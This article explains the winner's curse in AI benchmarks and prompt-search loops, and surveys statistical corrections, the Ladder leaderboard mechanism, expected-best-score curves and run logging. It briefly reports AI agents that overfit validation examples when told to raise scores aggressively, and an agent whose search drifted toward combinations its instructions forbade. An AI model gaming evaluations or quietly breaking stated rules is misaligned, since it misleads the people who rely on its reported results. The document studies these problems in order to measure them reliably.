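A retest on few questions is imprecise. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied language models that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scores better on a small, reused set of questions. The final score exceeded accuracy on other questions by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the measured improvement,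 but single estimates were still off by about 6 points. For comparison, the score of a model with 70% accuracy has a standard error of 5.7 points on 64 questions and 1.4 points on 1,000 questions.

Setting data aside for a retest also leaves less data for choosing. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) simulated a choice among 13 job-training sites. Choosing with half the data and evaluating with the other half reduced the average benefit of the chosen site by over 25%. A developer who can get new questions after choosing avoids this loss.

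### Comparing the winner with the luckiest of N

If no new data is available, a reader who knows the number of candidates and the spread of their scores can ask how high the best would have been by luck alone. Suppose the usual prompt averages 70 points, single runs have a standard deviation of 2, and the best of ten new prompts scores 74. A single run of an equally good prompt would score that high only 2.3% of the time. But the chance that at least one of ten would do so is

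1 − Φ(2)^10 = 21%

so the result is weak evidence that the new prompt is better. To have less than a 5% chance of arising by luck, the winning score would have to exceed 73.3 with one prompt, 75.1 with ten and 76.6 with a hundred.

This calculation treats the candidates' errors as independent. Ten slight rewordings of one prompt may share most of their errors, in which case the threshold for ten is too strict. The comparison also doesn't estimate how good the winner is. Subtracting the gain expected from luck in the best of ten from the winner's score would be right only if the prompts were equally good.

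### Using the runner-up's score

Shrinkage can estimate the winner's quality, but it requires an assumption about how much the candidates differ. The method of Andrews and colleagues uses the runner-up's score instead. Suppose two prompts have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard error of 2 points, and the runner-up scores 70. The other prompt could win only by scoring above 70, so its score comes from a bell curve with everything below 70 cut off. If x is the winner's score, y the runner-up's and σ the standard error, the corrected estimate is the true quality μ that solves

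[1 − Φ((x − μ)/σ)] / [1 − Φ((y − μ)/σ)] = 1/2

The left-hand side is the chance that a winner of quality μ would score at least x. Setting it to one half gives an estimate of μ that is equally likely to be too high or too low. Setting it to 0.025 and 0.975 gives the ends of a 95% interval.

| Winner's score (runner-up: 70) | Corrected estimate | Ordinary 95% interval | Corrected 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
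| 76 | 76.0 | 72.1 to 79.9 | 71.9 to 79.9 |
| 72 | 71.4 | 68.1 to 75.9 | 64.1 to 75.9 |
| 71 | 68.9 | 67.1 to 74.9 | 56.0 to 74.6 |

A clear winner's score needs almost no correction. When the top two scores are close, the corrected estimate can fall below the runner-up's score and its interval becomes very wide, because even a much worse prompt would probably have scored just above 70 if it had happened to win.

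These intervals are reliable for each possible winner separately. If they only need to be reliable on average over whichever prompt wins, it is simpler to widen the ordinary interval from 1.96 standard errors on each side to 2.24 for two prompts, or 2.80 for ten. Andrews and colleagues recommend a hybrid that applies the cut-off calculation but never goes outside a 99.5% version of the widened interval. When the winner scores 71, the hybrid interval stays between about 65 and 77.

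Andrews and colleagues applied the method to JOBSTART, an American trial of job training for high-school dropouts in the 1980s. At the San Jose site, participants earned over $6,500 more than the control group in the third and fourth years, while the other 12 sites showed little effect. The US Department of Labor then had the program tried at 12 new sites, where participants earned $1,135 less than the control group. San Jose was so far ahead of the other original sites that the correction changed its estimate by at most $3, so the program had probably worked there for reasons that the new sites couldn't reproduce. The winner's curse can be much larger in a trial like this, since even if training had no effect anywhere, the best of the 13 sites would typically have appeared to raise earnings by more than $2,750. Andrews and colleagues had to infer the standard errors for the sites because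 the original study didn't report them.

The method also assumes that the errors are close to normal and that their correlations can be estimated. According to *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024), the hybrid remains slightly too conservative even when the winner is obvious. The bigger obstacle for readers of AI benchmarks is that they need the runner-up's score. If the developer hides the true runner-up and shows a weaker one, the correction will be too small.

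### Correcting a whole leaderboard

Leaderboards that publish every model's result on every task make this easier. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) corrected the scores of 173 models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The researchers' program drew 268 tasks at random, with repeats allowed, ranked the models again, and measured how far the new leader's score on those tasks exceeded its score on the full set. They averaged this excess over 5,000 repetitions and scaled it down to allow for the smaller number of tasks. Drawing whole tasks accounts for models' tendency to fail the same ones.

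The correction lowered the two tied leaders' scores from 79.2% to 78.3%. This 0.9-point change is small, but it is larger than seven of the 13 increases in the benchmark's top score in 2025. Thirteen models scored too close to the top to separate. The bias is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so cutting it to 0.3 points would take about 4,500 tasks.

To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half the tasks in each of several benchmarks and scored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the top-ranked model's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. It accounts only for chance in which tasks a benchmark includes. It can't correct for variants or runs that a developer discarded before submitting, because those aren't in the data.

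### Why a reused test wears out

The corrections so far assume that the candidates don't depend on earlier scores. In a machine-learning competition, participants submit answers to hidden questions, see their score, and adjust the next submission, so the scores gradually reveal the hidden answers.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how a participant can inflate her test score through repeated submissions, without any skill at the task. On a test with yes-or-no questions, she submits many sets of random answers and keeps those that score above 50%. She then submits the most common answer to each question among the kept sets. Each kept set is right slightly more often than chance, and voting combines these small advantages. With 4,000 questions and 1,000 random submissions, the best single submission would score about 52.6%, and the vote about 61%. Both would score 50% on new questions.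 With k submissions and n questions, the vote's overstatement grows like √(k/n), much faster than that of the best of k independent scores.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, releases less information:

1. The host chooses a margin, such as 1 point.
2. It scores each new submission privately.
3. If the score beats the participant's displayed best by more than the margin, the host displays the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
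4. Otherwise, it displays the old best again.

Suppose the display shows 70. A submission that scores 70.6 leaves it at 70, so the participant can't tell that score from a 50. A score of 71.4 raises the display to 71. On a scale of 0 to 100, the display can rise only about a hundred times, however many submissions the participant makes. That limits how many different sequences of feedback she could receive, and therefore how closely she can fit her submissions to the hidden answers.

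With a suitable margin, the displayed score is very likely to differ from the true quality of the participant's best submission by no more than a constant times

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

For 4,000 questions, increasing the number of submissions from 1,000 to a million raises this bound by only 13%. But even with 1,000 submissions, the bound is about 16 points before multiplying by its constant factor, which is much too loose to show how accurate a particular leaderboard is. Blum and Hardt prove that no leaderboard can guarantee an error below roughly √(log k / n), or about 4 points with 1,000 submissions. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) gives a randomized version whose bound shrinks as n^(−0.4) instead of n^(−1/3).

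Choosing the margin is hard because a wide one hides real progress and a narrow one reveals too much. Blum and Hardt's practical version sets it to one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. They tried this on 1,785 submissions to a real contest on Kaggle, a competition website, and got nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard. This shows that the Ladder did little harm, but the contest had seen little overfitting, so the result doesn't show that the Ladder was needed.

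The guarantee also assumes one account per participant. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of questions needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one person holds. The Ladder requires the host to keep the answers secret, but a developer with its own copy of a public benchmark can see every score.

Reuse has often done less damage in practice than the theory allows. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) cites an analysis of over a hundred Kaggle competitions that found little severe overfitting. Blum and Hardt suggest one reason is that people who look only at whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are effectively running the Ladder on themselves. AI agents may be less restrained. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), agents that could see individual validation examples and were told to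 raise the score aggressively found strategies that didn't work without that access.

Stricter rules for accepting changes have had mixed results. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) reports that one new rule cut the share of false improvements that a self-improving system accepted from as much as 20.7% to zero. But none of the rules that Hu and Tang tested produced better final instructions than keeping whatever scored higher. Both findings can be right, because a rule that rejects every false improvement may also reject many real ones.

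### Plotting the expected best result

Sometimes the reader wants to know what score to expect from a search of a given size. A small laboratory that can afford only ten training runs learns little from the best result of another laboratory's two hundred runs. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) therefore propose plotting the expected best score against the number of trials, where each trial trains a model with randomly chosen settings.

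The plot needs no extra experiments. If B trials give the scores v₁ to v_B, sorted from lowest to highest, the estimate for the best of n is the sum over i of

vᵢ × [(i/B)^n − ((i−1)/B)^n]

The bracket is the chance that vᵢ is the highest of n scores drawn at random from the B, with repeats allowed.

In one comparison, a simple text classifier had a higher expected score than a neural network up to about ten trials, and the neural network did better with more trials. Two honest researchers with different budgets could therefore disagree about which method was better. Yet none of the 50 conference papers that Dodge and colleagues checked reported all the information they recommend including.

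Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the estimate is too low on average, because the same mediocre score can be drawn more than once. Their alternative averages the highest score from every possible group of n different trials, as the standard pass@k estimator does. The table shows both estimates for five trials that scored 60, 62, 65, 66 and 72.

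| Number of trials, n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 65.0 | 67.2 | 68.5 | 69.9 |
| Unbiased estimate | 65.0 | 67.8 | 69.5 | 72.0 |

At n = 5, the unbiased estimate is the highest score observed, so it depends entirely on one result. In *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021), Dodge and colleagues found that this instability more often led to the wrong conclusion about which of two models was better. They still recommend the original estimator. The choice matters mostly when n is close to B, so it is better to run more trials than the largest n on the plot.

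Either curve needs a measure of uncertainty. Tang and colleagues found that resampling the observed trials, a common method, gave 95% intervals that contained the true value only about 70% of the time at n = 20. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) provides confidence bands that are valid for any number of trials and any distribution of scores.

The curve also doesn't remove the winner's curse, because it estimates how high the best validation score will be, and that score may still overstate the chosen model's quality. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue for estimating how well the result of a search with a given budget performs on fresh data. Their method freezes a shortlist after the search and repeatedly splits a separate set of questions in two. Candidates that score higher on one part get more weight, and the other part supplies the score.

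### Recording the search

All these methods except a fresh retest depend on knowing what the developer tried. A useful record lists every run, including failed ones, with the model variant, prompt, settings and evaluator. It also includes the rule for deciding when to stop. Suppose a tester reruns a benchmark until the score is at least one standard deviation above the model's average. On average, she will need about six runs and publish a score about 1.5 standard deviations too high. A reader who assumed she had planned six runs and kept the best would subtract only 1.27.

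Preregistration means fixing the plan before collecting results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers it best practice, and says it includes reviewing and approving draft reports before work on the model begins. The Network also asks evaluators to divide a benchmark into three sets: a few questions to explore with, 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score. Logs should identify each run as debugging, development or final. On a benchmark of 500 questions, the final set would have 100 to 150, so a score of 70% would have a standard error of about 4 points, compared with 2 if all 500 were used.

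In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and collected 730 recommendations. The reporting framework they built from these includes preregistration, held-out data and run logs. Their online system, which gathers published results into a common format, covers less than the framework. It leaves commitments made before testing to preregistration systems, because requiring evaluators to enter unpublished information might discourage them from using the system. A complete card could therefore still omit the number of discarded runs.

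Published results often lack much simpler information. Across 5,816 models, 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them, and 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Readers therefore have little to check the results against, though this doesn't show that developers select them.

### An agent that logs every attempt

*An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026) gives an example of a fuller record. An AI coding agent searched for better ways to combine 23 professional forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. It worked with four files: written instructions, a scoring program it wasn't allowed to change, one script it could edit, and a log. After each edit, the agent ran the scoring program, kept the change if the forecast error fell, and otherwise restored the previous best version. The log recorded every attempt,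 including crashes, and a saved copy of each version of the script let others recompute its score.

Shin ran three searches with 661 attempts in total, using data up to 2016. He assembled the data for 2017–2025 only after the searches ended, then scored each winning script on it once. The table gives forecast errors relative to a simple average of the forecasts, so values below 1 are improvements.

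| Search | Attempts | Data used in the search | New data | New data without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 232 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 228 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 201 | 0.81 | 1.09 | 1.17 |

The third search looked better than the first on the old data but did worse than the simple average on the new data. The second kept well under half of its apparent improvement. With only 36 new quarters, none of the improvements was statistically significant. The pandemic year also had a large effect, so the gap between old and new results doesn't measure the effect of selection alone.

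The agent was instructed not to combine the original method with others, but was also encouraged to try radical approaches if progress stalled. Its searches drifted toward the prohibited combinations, which was visible in the log but not in the scores. A reader of the log can see when an agent stops following a rule written in ordinary language, which a scoring program can't easily enforce.

Shin warns that the new data may not have been entirely new to the agent, since its language model could have learned about those years in training. Choosing the second search because it did best on the new data would be another selection, this time from three searches.

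### What outsiders can't check

An outsider can rerun a published winner, compare a dated plan with the final report, and recompute the scores in a log. But they can't tell whether the developer tried the plan in private before registering it, looked at the final questions early, or deleted a whole search along with its log. Shin's log is complete for the searches it covers, but a log can't show that no other searches were run.

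Whoever runs the test can check more. A leaderboard's operator can count the variants it tested, though Arena's policy doesn't require Arena to publish the number. An independent tester with private questions doesn't need the count, because a single new score is unbiased no matter how many attempts came before it. But if the developer can try several such testers and publish only one result, it can again select the best score.
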